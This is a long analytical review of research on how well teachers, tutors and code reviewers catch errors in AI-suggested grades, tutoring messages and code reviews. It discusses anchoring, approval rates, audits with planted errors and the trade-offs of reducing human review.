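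Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect came through teachers' opinions of the grader. For harsh scores, they attribute about 73 per cent of the effect to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility, meaning how accountable teachers thought the grader was for its decisions. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers suggest that a strict mark makes an AI look competent, so teachers leave the mark unchanged. They argue that low opinions of the AI encouraged teachers to correct its lenient scores.

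The explanation for harsh scores is hard to reconcile with the ratings. It requires the AI label to raise teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, and Goulas and colleagues write that it did. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, so the AI was still rated lower when the score was harsh, though by a smaller margin. Teachers rated the grader after deciding whether to change the score, and those who left it unchanged may have rated the grader highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. The evidence that the label affected the marks comes from random assignment and doesn't depend on this explanation.

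### How far the result reaches

The teachers had the authority to change the score and a checklist that showed what it should be, but many still left part of the error in place. This suggests that authority and information are not enough. However, the teachers also had little reason to take care. The survey took about seven minutes, the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real pupil would receive the mark.

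Real marking has no such checklist. Goulas and colleagues think a teacher who must judge alone whether an argument is sound may rely more on the suggested mark, or may ignore it and decide independently. The error was also large, at three points out of ten, and each teacher saw only one. A teacher who uses the same tool for a year could learn what mistakes it tends to make, or could stop checking for them.

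The experiment compares two labels rather than supervised and unsupervised marking. In one sense the teachers improved the result, since the average gap was below three points in every group. But every suggested score was wrong, so teachers could not spoil a correct mark, and one who distrusted every suggestion would have looked like an excellent supervisor. In terms of the earlier formula, the machine's error rate was 100 per cent and the threshold for improving the result was zero.

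The published experiment also differs from the plan that Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered before it began, in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. They planned to split 600 teachers into two groups, one for each label, and measure how close the teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The published experiment has more than twice as many teachers, which makes the estimates more precise. It also uses a different outcome, but this matters little in the harsh version, because any mark between 5 and 8 that is closer to the suggested score is further from the fair one. The public registration doesn't list separate tests of harsh and lenient errors, so the contrast between them needs confirmation more than the other results do.

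### Suggested marks on real tests

A trial at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel used real student work and included marking without a machine's suggestion. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 score short handwritten answers from two undergraduate courses. The model scored each answer five times against a detailed grading key. The software suggested the highest of the five scores, because the researchers consider a mark that is too low more harmful to a student than one that is too high. A human grader then saw the answer, all five scores and the model's reasoning, and accepted or overruled the suggestion.

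Six experienced graders took part in a comparison of marking with and without the model. For each of six questions, two of them marked the same 30 answers. Marking with the model took about 23 per cent less time, though the confidence interval runs from 1 to 41 per cent.

The researchers compared the model's scores with the spread between the two graders' marks. Its middle score most often matched one of the two human marks or lay between them. In about 3 per cent of comparisons between a grader and the model, the difference was larger than any between two graders. Short mathematics answers with a step-by-step key are much easier to grade than Estonian essays, and it is easier for a model's score to fall within the human range.

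When graders saw the model's scores, their marks typically moved closer to each other, although the average difference stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, in which people's later judgements shift towards the first number they see. Several graders said they felt more consistent, but closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better marking, because two graders who accept the same wrong mark also agree perfectly. The supervision evidently worked where a grader overruled a badly wrong score. However, the trial had no planted errors, so it can't show how many wrong scores the graders accepted.

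On one question, a grader's agreement with the model fell to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both graders had applied a step that the grading key didn't mention, while the model had followed the key as written. An override in such a case points to a gap in the key, and a school would be mistaken to count it as a machine error.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also hoped that disagreement among the model's five scores would show which answers needed review, but they found no threshold that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation. In the British study, Corsi and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in each mark and found the responses uninformative. The method Agarwal and colleagues propose for dividing cases between people and an AI needs a trustworthy probability for each mark, which neither approach supplied.

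### Two registered experiments

Two further experiments would fill some of these gaps, but neither registration lists results. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a planned experiment in which about 1,500 teachers would mark several short examples. They would see no suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the suggested grades would be accurate and others inaccurate, so the researchers could measure how often teachers override correct grades as well as how often they miss errors. The group without suggestions would show how far teachers' marks are from the correct ones when they grade without AI.

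The other experiment, planned in *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), would have 3,000 teachers each mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third would receive a trained assistant that is either fair or systematically harsh. The researchers would also vary the pupil's name on otherwise identical scripts to find out whether AI help reduces or increases bias in the teachers' marks. Teachers' responses to the harsh assistant would show whether they resist a strict machine when they have to read the work themselves, without a checklist that reveals the answer.

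## What happens when teachers and tutors approve drafts written by a model?

Models also draft comments and replies to pupils. These are harder to judge than a mark, because many different replies can be acceptable and a true statement can still be the wrong thing to send. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) gives the most detailed record of people supervising such drafts, from an online maths trial in five UK secondary schools.

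### From a wrong answer to an approved message

Eedi runs a maths platform that the schools use for an hour a week. Each multiple-choice question has four options, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misunderstanding. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received one of three kinds of help. The 91 pupils in the control group saw a hint Eedi had written in advance for that wrong answer. The other 74 entered a text chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM, a model Google had adapted for teaching.

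In a supervised chat, the platform gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, with instructions to ask short guiding questions without revealing the answer. The tutor had to send LearnLM's draft unchanged, edit it or replace it before any message reached the pupil. Tutors were supposed to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring pupils themselves on the same day. The pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but didn't know in which chats.

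### What the pupils learned

The table shows estimated success rates, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance. Each range in brackets is a 95 per cent credible interval, meaning it has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | Any later question in the unit right | First question of the next unit right |
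|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) |
| Human tutor | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Pupils did much better on the second try after a chat than after a hint. Part of this gap may be due to pupils who cancelled a chat before the first message. They got a hint instead and counted as hint cases, and they may have been less inclined to try. This shouldn't distort the comparison between the two kinds of chat, because pupils couldn't tell which kind they were cancelling.

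The two kinds of chat differed noticeably only on the next unit, where supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead (interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers put the probability that the supervised chats were better at 93.6 per cent. This comparison uses 704 chats, but they involved at most 74 pupils. Eedi said in its press release that the AI doubled the human tutor's impact, because the gain over hints was about 10 points with LearnLM and 4.5 without. But the interval for the human tutor's gain runs from −0.7 to +9.7, so the ratio is very uncertain.

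Craig Barton reports in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that Bibi Groot, who co-led the research at Eedi, thinks the difference may come from tutoring style. LearnLM asked pupils to reflect on their own reasoning, while the human tutors tended to diagnose the mistake and fix it quickly. Supervised chats were also longer on average, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), so the extra time may have helped.

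A tutor who was a qualified teacher approved every LearnLM draft that pupils received, so the trial can't show whether the supervisors improved on the model. Despite this supervision, the Stanford SCALE Initiative, in *Research Notes*, takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

### Two approval rates for the same drafts

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4 per cent) unchanged and altered or replaced the other 926. According to the research paper, tutors approved 76.4 per cent of drafts with no edits or with changes of only one or two characters. Eedi's press release puts this figure at 82.3 per cent.

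The higher figure, 82.3 per cent, appears to be an arithmetical slip. It is the sum of 74.4, 5.5 and 2.4, but the last two are percentages of the 926 altered drafts only: 5.5 per cent of those had a one-character change and 2.4 per cent a two-character change. Together they make up about 73 drafts, or 2 per cent of all 3,617, which brings the total to 76.4 per cent. Eedi's *Launched*, a later post about the follow-up trial, uses the 74.4 per cent figure.

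Most of the one-character edits removed or changed an emoji, but one corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3. The 76.4 per cent figure counts that draft as approved, even though the tutor had caught a mathematical error.

### What an approval rate leaves out

In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the model's error rate, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate:

approval rate = 1 − *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*

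One approval rate can't determine three unknowns. Here are three invented tutors who each review 1,000 drafts and approve 75 per cent of them:

| Tutor | Flawed drafts | Flawed drafts corrected | Good drafts changed | Flawed messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with fairly good drafts | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Lax, with poor drafts | 500 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Fussy, with faultless drafts | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

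If the rate later rose to 90 per cent, the model might have improved or the tutors might have stopped reading closely. To find out which, someone other than the tutor who approved the drafts has to check a sample of them for missed errors. Another way is to plant known errors in drafts and see whether tutors catch them.

The audit in the Eedi trial looked mainly at the 926 drafts that the supervising tutors had altered or replaced. The tutors reviewed these after the trial, with a Gemini model doing the first round of sorting and researchers checking the results. They found no harmful content and five factual errors, all of which tutors had already changed. The researchers report the errors as 0.1 per cent of all 3,617 drafts, and Eedi's press release calls the review a full audit of all AI-generated messages. But the review for errors did not cover the 2,691 drafts that tutors had sent unchanged,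 so it could not find errors that tutors had missed, and 0.1 per cent is a minimum. The reviewers were also checking their own group's work.

The edits show that the tutors were often reading the drafts. A tutor who was only clicking through would probably have missed a wrong digit, or a draft that misreported which option the pupil chose. Half of the edits changed 59 characters or more. This is evidence that supervision changed what pupils saw, but it doesn't show what share of the drafts' errors the tutors caught.

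### How much was there to catch?

If only factual errors count, five of the 3,617 drafts were wrong, or one for about every 722 sound drafts. By the earlier formula, review would reduce errors only if a tutor were more than 722 times as likely to correct a wrong draft as to spoil a sound one. This is less demanding than it seems, because rewording a sound draft does no harm if the new version is also sound. But with so few errors, there was little room for improvement unless the tutors missed many.

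Most edits had other purposes. The researchers classed 44.3 per cent of them as changes to the pace of the conversation, 33.6 per cent as improvements to factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5 per cent as changes to tone. In one draft, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. In a typical pacing edit, LearnLM asked for a further explanation after the pupil had found the right answer, and the tutor let the pupil return to the lesson instead.

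Pacing accounts for about 410 drafts. If a question that exasperates a pupil is an error, the model made hundreds of errors and the tutors corrected many of them. But Groot hypothesises that LearnLM's persistent questioning led to the better results on the next unit. If she is right, some pacing edits may have been false overrides, removing questions that would have helped. The tutors had good reason to worry about losing a frustrated pupil's attention, and the researchers describe the choice as a constant judgement call. Only a comparison with unedited drafts could show how often the tutors judged correctly.

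### Several pupils at once

In interviews, five of the tutors praised the model's questions, and three said they had learned from them. One said she was disappointed when a chat came without AI suggestions. Barton describes more mixed views across the whole group, including a few sceptics who worried about their future role. In a survey, 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was its support for helping several students at once.

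Tutors who handle more chats at once have less time to check each draft. The trial can't show whether tutors checked less when they were busy, because they moved between the two kinds of chat within the same hour and the researchers don't report how editing varied with workload.

In an informal test afterwards, six tutors worked as usual while six others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. The test ended when the working tutor pressed a help button or left a chat inactive for more than a minute. On average, tutors handled 2.3 chats at once on their own and 3.5 with LearnLM's drafts. The supervised chats took longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the estimated number completed in an hour rose only from 35 to 41. This would reduce the cost of a chat from about £1.00 to £0.86.

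The test did not measure errors, and a tutor who approved every draft unread would have scored very well. A typical supervised chat in the main trial had about eight turns. At 41 chats an hour, that is one turn every 11 seconds, or about 22 seconds for each tutor message if half the turns were the pupil's. In that time the tutor has to read the pupil's reply, remember which problem it concerns and judge the draft. Faas and colleagues studied graders who had even less time per answer, and those graders gave up on a full check.

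### The larger trials

Brazão (2026) registered a larger follow-up by Eedi in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. Eedi planned for 1,200 pupils and reported at the launch that 1,525 were taking part in ten schools. Each pupil spends a full term in one of four groups, which get Eedi's standard materials, a human tutor, a supervised model, or a supervised model that also receives the pupil's learning history. The main outcome is an independent maths test, which is a better measure of lasting learning than the next question on the platform. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but none appear to be public yet. Tutors review every AI message in this trial too, so even a clear result won't show what their review contributes.

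Eedi already plans to reduce that review. Barton describes a move towards an AI that runs independently, with a human moderator who steps in when the system flags a conversation. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) is the registration for a separate trial in the 2026–27 school year, in which the AI opens a dialogue after a wrong answer and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration does not mention tutors approving individual messages. In the first trial, tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, and it is still unknown whether pupils would have learned less without those changes. A newer model may need fewer changes, but a pupil who believes a wrong explanation has no reason to ask for a human tutor.

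### Earlier trials: better teaching and quicker planning

Tutor CoPilot leaves the tutor more to decide by offering three suggested replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. Stanford researchers tested the tool with 1,000 elementary school pupils between March and May 2024. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative, pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached 9 points among pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool were also 10 points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking.

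These gains came from helping tutors teach, and they aren't evidence that tutors caught bad suggestions. Less experienced tutors may have gained most because the suggestions were better than what they would have written. If so, they were usually right to follow them. But these tutors may also be less able to recognise when a suggestion is bad.

A 2026 Stanford research brief, summarised by Langreo (2026) in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports that the strongest results so far come from tools that human tutors use. When pupils work directly with an AI, human oversight helps with engagement but not achievement. The brief describes the evidence on AI tutoring as limited and covers a wide range of types of oversight.

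Researchers studying lesson planning with AI have mainly measured how long it takes. In an English trial published in December 2024, teachers using ChatGPT spent 69 per cent as much time planning as a comparison group working without AI, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*. In an autumn 2025 trial of Aila, a lesson-planning assistant, involving 464 primary teachers, the figure was 76 per cent, although the comparison group could use other AI tools. Use of the tools declined during both ten-week trials. Teachers kept the final say over their plans, but the time saved doesn't show how carefully they checked them, because skipping the checks also saves time.

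### Useful comments and unreliable scores

Marking tools often produce a comment and a score together, and teachers may trust one more than the other. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI platform. Pupils submitted 936 pieces of work in 33 classrooms. Teachers could let pupils see the AI's comments and revise their work before the teacher gave a final grade.

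Many teachers valued the comments as a first draft but found the scores inconsistent. One had set an assignment worth 10 points, and the tool marked some pupils out of 20. Another said the tool deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. An English teacher's pupils asked why such positive feedback came with a low score.

Some teachers also found problems with the comments. Of the 13 who returned a survey, 57 per cent found the feedback clear and usable, 24 per cent called it vague or unhelpful, and 18 per cent called it incorrect or misleading. Each teacher counts equally in these percentages, so the last group is only two or three people. The teachers were volunteers, and two of the seven researchers came from the firm Hensun Innovation.

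A comment that praises a weak argument is harder to spot than a score out of 20 on a 10-point assignment, so teachers may have trusted the comments partly because their errors were less visible. Tian and colleagues compared neither the comments nor the scores with independent marking, and they did not measure how many wrong scores teachers corrected. Distrusting the scores does not guarantee that teachers will correct them, as the Greek teachers' response to wrong grades showed.

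### A comment the teacher had not seen

Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built a grading tool after two days of school trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments (*I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson, 2026). The tool could send a grade and comment straight to the pupil. A pupil later told Swanson that he had redone an assignment because of an encouraging comment, which Swanson had neither written nor seen.

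In April 2026 he removed the automatic return. The tool now puts every draft on a dashboard, where he can edit, override, reject or return it. The comment that troubled him contained no error, and he might have sent it unchanged had he read it first, in which case his approval would not have changed the outcome. He objected that the pupil had received the comment as a teacher's judgement when the teacher had not made one.

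Swanson says that a reviewer must check the work against the rubric, not just glance at the draft and click. The dashboard lets him do this but can't ensure that he does, and he gives no figures for how often he changes a draft. Some of the tool's errors still reach pupils, who have occasionally lost points because a screenshot was cut off or the writing was too faint. Swanson restored the points when they complained. He finds that pupils challenge the AI more readily than they would challenge him. Their complaints help him catch errors he missed, though mainly marks that are too low.

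## Do code reviewers find the faults that an automated review missed?

A teacher who supervises automated marking sees a suggested mark for every essay, but a developer who supervises an automated code review sees comments on only some lines, and some of those comments are wrong. Judging the comments is much like judging a suggested mark. Lines without comments are harder to interpret, because the code may be sound, the tool may have missed a fault, or it may have been told to leave out minor findings. A developer who assumes that these lines are sound checks only what the tool flagged.

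### Seventy-two reviews with planted issues

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave small programs with planted issues to 29 developers, who had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The six programs, each written in both Java and Python, ranged from 75 to 528 lines and contained 48 planted issues in total. Most of these made the code slower, more repetitive or harder to maintain. The rest, 22 per cent in Java and 36 per cent in Python, were functional defects, such as a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

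Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In the first condition, they wrote their review from scratch. In the second, they received a GPT-4 review and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. For the third, the researchers wrote a review that covered every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automated. They used this review to represent a future tool that finds every important issue. The analysis uses 24 reviews per condition, covering the same programs.

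| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
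| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept most of the issues that GPT-4 listed, 89 per cent on average according to the paper, but the averages in the table imply 81 per cent (7.1 of 8.8). Both figures can be right if the researchers calculated a percentage for each review and then averaged the percentages.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. Unaided developers found half of the planted issues. If the developers given GPT-4's reviews had kept all of its correct findings and found half of the issues it missed, they would have reached 71 per cent. They reached only 50 per cent, which suggests that they found about one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed (8 of 58 percentage points). This estimate is rough because it compares an average with a median and assumes that nobody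 deleted a correct finding. The missed issues may also have been harder for people to find, in which case 71 per cent was not a realistic target.

Developers who were given the automated review still looked for issues themselves. They added 4.7 on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked unaided, but hardly any of the issues they added were planted faults.

Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. The GPT-4 review led to longer lists, but the additional issues were mostly minor. The raters agreed only modestly, though they rarely gave an issue opposite ratings.

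Starting from an automated review also made developers' reviews more alike. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in all three conditions, but developers who started from an automated review tended to comment on the lines it had marked. For one program, three unaided reviewers found eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments found three. A team that asks two people to review a change expects them to notice different things, which is less likely if both start from the same automated review.

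The experiment had too few reviews to rule out a sizeable effect of GPT-4's review on whether reviewers find the planted issues. The estimated effect on the odds of finding one is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have too few participants and call for replications.

### Findings about GPT-4 and findings about people

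GPT-4 is now an old model, and it wrote its reviews from a one-sentence prompt asking for detailed feedback. It found 42 per cent of the planted issues and also raised many minor ones, but these results are weak evidence of how a current tool that can search a whole project before commenting would perform.

The developers' behaviour depends less on the model. Their attention also narrowed with the complete review, which the researchers had written themselves. That review identified every planted issue and raised no false alarms, but it didn't save time because developers still had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. A better model alone may therefore not save time either, though none of the time differences was statistically significant.

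These findings could change with experience, because the developers had no chance to learn where the tool was weak, as they might after months of use. The complete review also contained no false comments, so a developer who accepted it unread would have done as well as one who checked every line.

Two company studies from the same period also found that automated suggestions can slow reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which a model turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these changes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. Showing the changes to the code's author and collapsing them for the reviewer removed the delay.

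*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found that the average time to close a pull request at the appliance maker Beko rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced automated reviews. The comparison was over time in three projects, and each showed a different trend, so other changes may have contributed. Neither study measured how many faults the reviewers missed.

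### Where reviewers look

A reviewer who takes longer may be reading more carefully, or may only have more to read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how labelling code as machine-generated changes the way people read it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label saying that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them, along with the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

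Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code. The difference was negligible for simple passages, but it was about 5 seconds for a six-line passage, up from 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. The jumps between resting points stayed the same length. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so the researchers conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough. Many participants nevertheless said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

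Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found. The extra seconds may therefore have helped, even though the length of the jumps didn't change. Participants may also have spent some of that time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them used in their review.

Participants who trusted AI more tended to check labelled code for style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on its logic. A reviewer who expects a machine's code to be untidy but otherwise correct may be less likely to notice when a neatly written function computes the wrong result.

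The labels in this study marked code that a machine had supposedly written, not code that a machine had criticised, but a review tool's comments can also direct a reviewer's attention to particular lines. If those comments determine where the reviewer looks, the value of the human review depends heavily on what the tool leaves unmarked.

### What current review agents miss

A review agent is a model that can open files, search a project and run code before it writes its comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as review agents on 1,000 past code changes from 98 public projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had pointed out about half of these bugs before the team adopted the change, while the rest got past review and surfaced later.

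The agents received each project as it stood at the time, with all later history removed, and nobody told them there was a bug to find. They ranked their own comments by severity. Three models then decided by majority vote whether a comment described the known bug. Two of these three were also among the ten models tested.

In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7 per cent. Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It also found 64.2 per cent of those they had missed, which is strong evidence for using such a tool.

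Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would have found 82.1 per cent of the bugs. The agent alone would have missed 28.1 per cent, and human reviewers had caught about 36 per cent of those misses (10.2 percentage points). The 36 per cent isn't a general catch rate for human reviewers, because the researchers chose half the bugs from those that people had caught. The sample also excludes bugs that nobody ever discovered.

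The combined figure also assumes that people would find the same bugs after reading the agent's comments as they had found without them. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. If reviewers only accepted or rejected the agent's comments, the total could not exceed 71.9 per cent. There is still little direct evidence on how people review alongside newer tools. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which looks at pull requests written by AI, lists controlled studies of reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as future work.

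Yang and colleagues also found that the agents were less likely to catch a bug when a change was large or mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and configuration. In changes meant to fix an earlier bug, the odds of catching a bug (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) were about half those in new features, other things being equal. If an agent had a 72 per cent chance of catching a bug in a new feature, it would have about a 57 per cent chance in a similar bug fix. The researchers suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

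The odds of an agent detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. This helps explain why detection fell by up to 25.5 per cent on another 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8 per cent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent in the public projects. The models may also have seen some of the public code during training, but the researchers rule this out for the private code.

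When an automated review misses a bug, the agent has usually opened the faulty file. The six leading models opened that file in 95.6 per cent of reviews, commented on it in 80.2 per cent and identified the bug in 56.2 per cent. Opus 5 commented on the faulty file in 91.9 per cent of reviews but identified the bug in only 75 per cent, so in roughly one review in six it commented on the right file without identifying the bug. A human reviewer who deals with that comment may reasonably but wrongly assume that the file has been properly checked.

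A developer's explanation of a change can also mislead an agent. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a comment in the code both described its intended behaviour. The agents mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8 per cent of their steps. A person who reads only the description can make the same mistake, but one who tries the feature might find the fault.

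Human reviewers were better at finding problems that would make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs and bugs that made software unreliable. This difference may come partly from how the researchers collected the bugs. A bug that got past review entered the benchmark only if somebody later reported and fixed it, which is more likely when the bug is serious.

### Accepted comments and correct comments

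The benchmark measures how many known bugs an agent finds, but not how many of its comments are wrong. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others could have been useful, trivial or false, and a human reviewer would have to sort them.

Developers seem to act on most comments from automated reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 review comments by three agents in 341 public Python projects. Developers or agents had marked 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's.

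Anyone working on the pull request can close a discussion without changing the code, so a resolved comment isn't necessarily correct. Some unresolved comments were useful. In 114 of the 470 discussions of unresolved comments that the researchers read, the developer had accepted the suggestion. In another 112, developers explained that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 they said the suggestion was wrong. One pointed out that the check the agent suggested was already there, four lines above. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so the reasons for ignoring them are unknown.

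Core developers, those with the most experience of a project, gave a deliberate design choice as the reason in 29 per cent of their discussions, compared with 17 per cent for other developers. This fits the earlier point about epistemic access, because a reviewer new to a project may not know that odd-looking code is intentional and could have sound code changed on the agent's advice.

The acceptance rate depends heavily on what researchers count. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 per cent of code suggestions from agents and 56.5 per cent of those from people. The researchers counted suggestions that ended up in the code, a stricter test than whether somebody closed the discussion. Adopted suggestions from agents were also followed by larger increases in code size and complexity. At Beko, where code authors had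 to label each comment and "resolved" meant that they had implemented it, 73.8 per cent of comments were labelled resolved. These studies cover different tools and projects, so the difference between their rates does not measure a change over time.

Developers in the study by Cynthia and colleagues accepted 75.5 per cent of comments when the agent supplied a code change and 64.6 per cent when it did not. Comments with a code change may be better, but they also take less effort to adopt, and a proposed fix is not evidence that the code had a fault.

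Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, show that asking a model to explain its objections and propose a fix can make it more likely to reject code. They gave five models short programming exercises, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and did not let the models run the code. On one set of exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26 per cent of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73 per cent when it also had to explain any objection and propose a fix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 26 to 36 per cent, while the share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4 to 0.6 per cent.

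In signal detection terms, the longer instructions mainly lowered these models' threshold for objecting. The rates don't carry over to current agents, because these models are older than the best ones in the benchmark and the tests used short exercises rather than changes to a large project. But a reviewer still can't treat a detailed explanation and a neat correction as proof that the original code was wrong.

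### Can an automated review replace the human one?

Models now write code faster than people can review it, which makes it tempting to automate the review too. Yang and colleagues describe a "lights-off" software factory, in which models write and review code with little or no human supervision. Their benchmark gives the idea some support. The best agent found most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at about $3 and ten minutes per change, and adding the human reviews raised the share of bugs found by only 10 percentage points.

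Whether those 10 points justify a person's time depends partly on how many changes contain a bug. The benchmark can't show this, because every change in it contains one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 routine changes contain a bug. At the benchmark's rates, the agent would find 36 of these bugs and miss 14, and a person who caught 36 per cent of the misses would find 5 more. Reviewing all 1,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about 33 hours for each additional bug. If 300 of the changes contained a bug, the same 167 hours would yield about 30 more, or one every five to six hours. It would be a waste to spend 33 hours finding a misaligned button, but it could be worthwhile for a fault that exposes customers' payment details.

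Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports going without human supervision only for narrow, low-stakes changes, and that an accountable person should keep the final decision on consequential ones. The results fit this advice, but a team can't use them to identify a category of changes that is safe to leave to an agent. Agents do better on small, uniform changes, but they are also more likely to miss less severe bugs. A team can measure the size of a change in advance, but it can't know whether a bug will be visible in the changed lines, since a two-line change can break a function in another file.

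Somebody also has to decide which changes are low-stakes. If they rely on the author's description, the decision can fail in the same way as the Selenium review, where every model treated the stated intention as true. A person reviewing the remaining changes can add most by reading code the agent did not comment on, especially in large or mixed changes and in bug fixes, and by checking what else in the project depends on that code.

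## What happens to human review when code is written faster than people can read it?

Reviewers need time to read the code that an automated review did not comment on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company where the number of changes to review tripled in about a year.

### A target of twice the output

The company, which the researchers don't name, sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on its spending on coding tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label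 for AI-authored work, up from almost none.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The number of developers submitting pull requests must also have grown about 1.5-fold (3.1 ÷ 2.09), so the load doubled because each developer submitted twice as many. Hiring more engineers would not reduce the load per reviewer if they submit pull requests at the same rate as everyone else.

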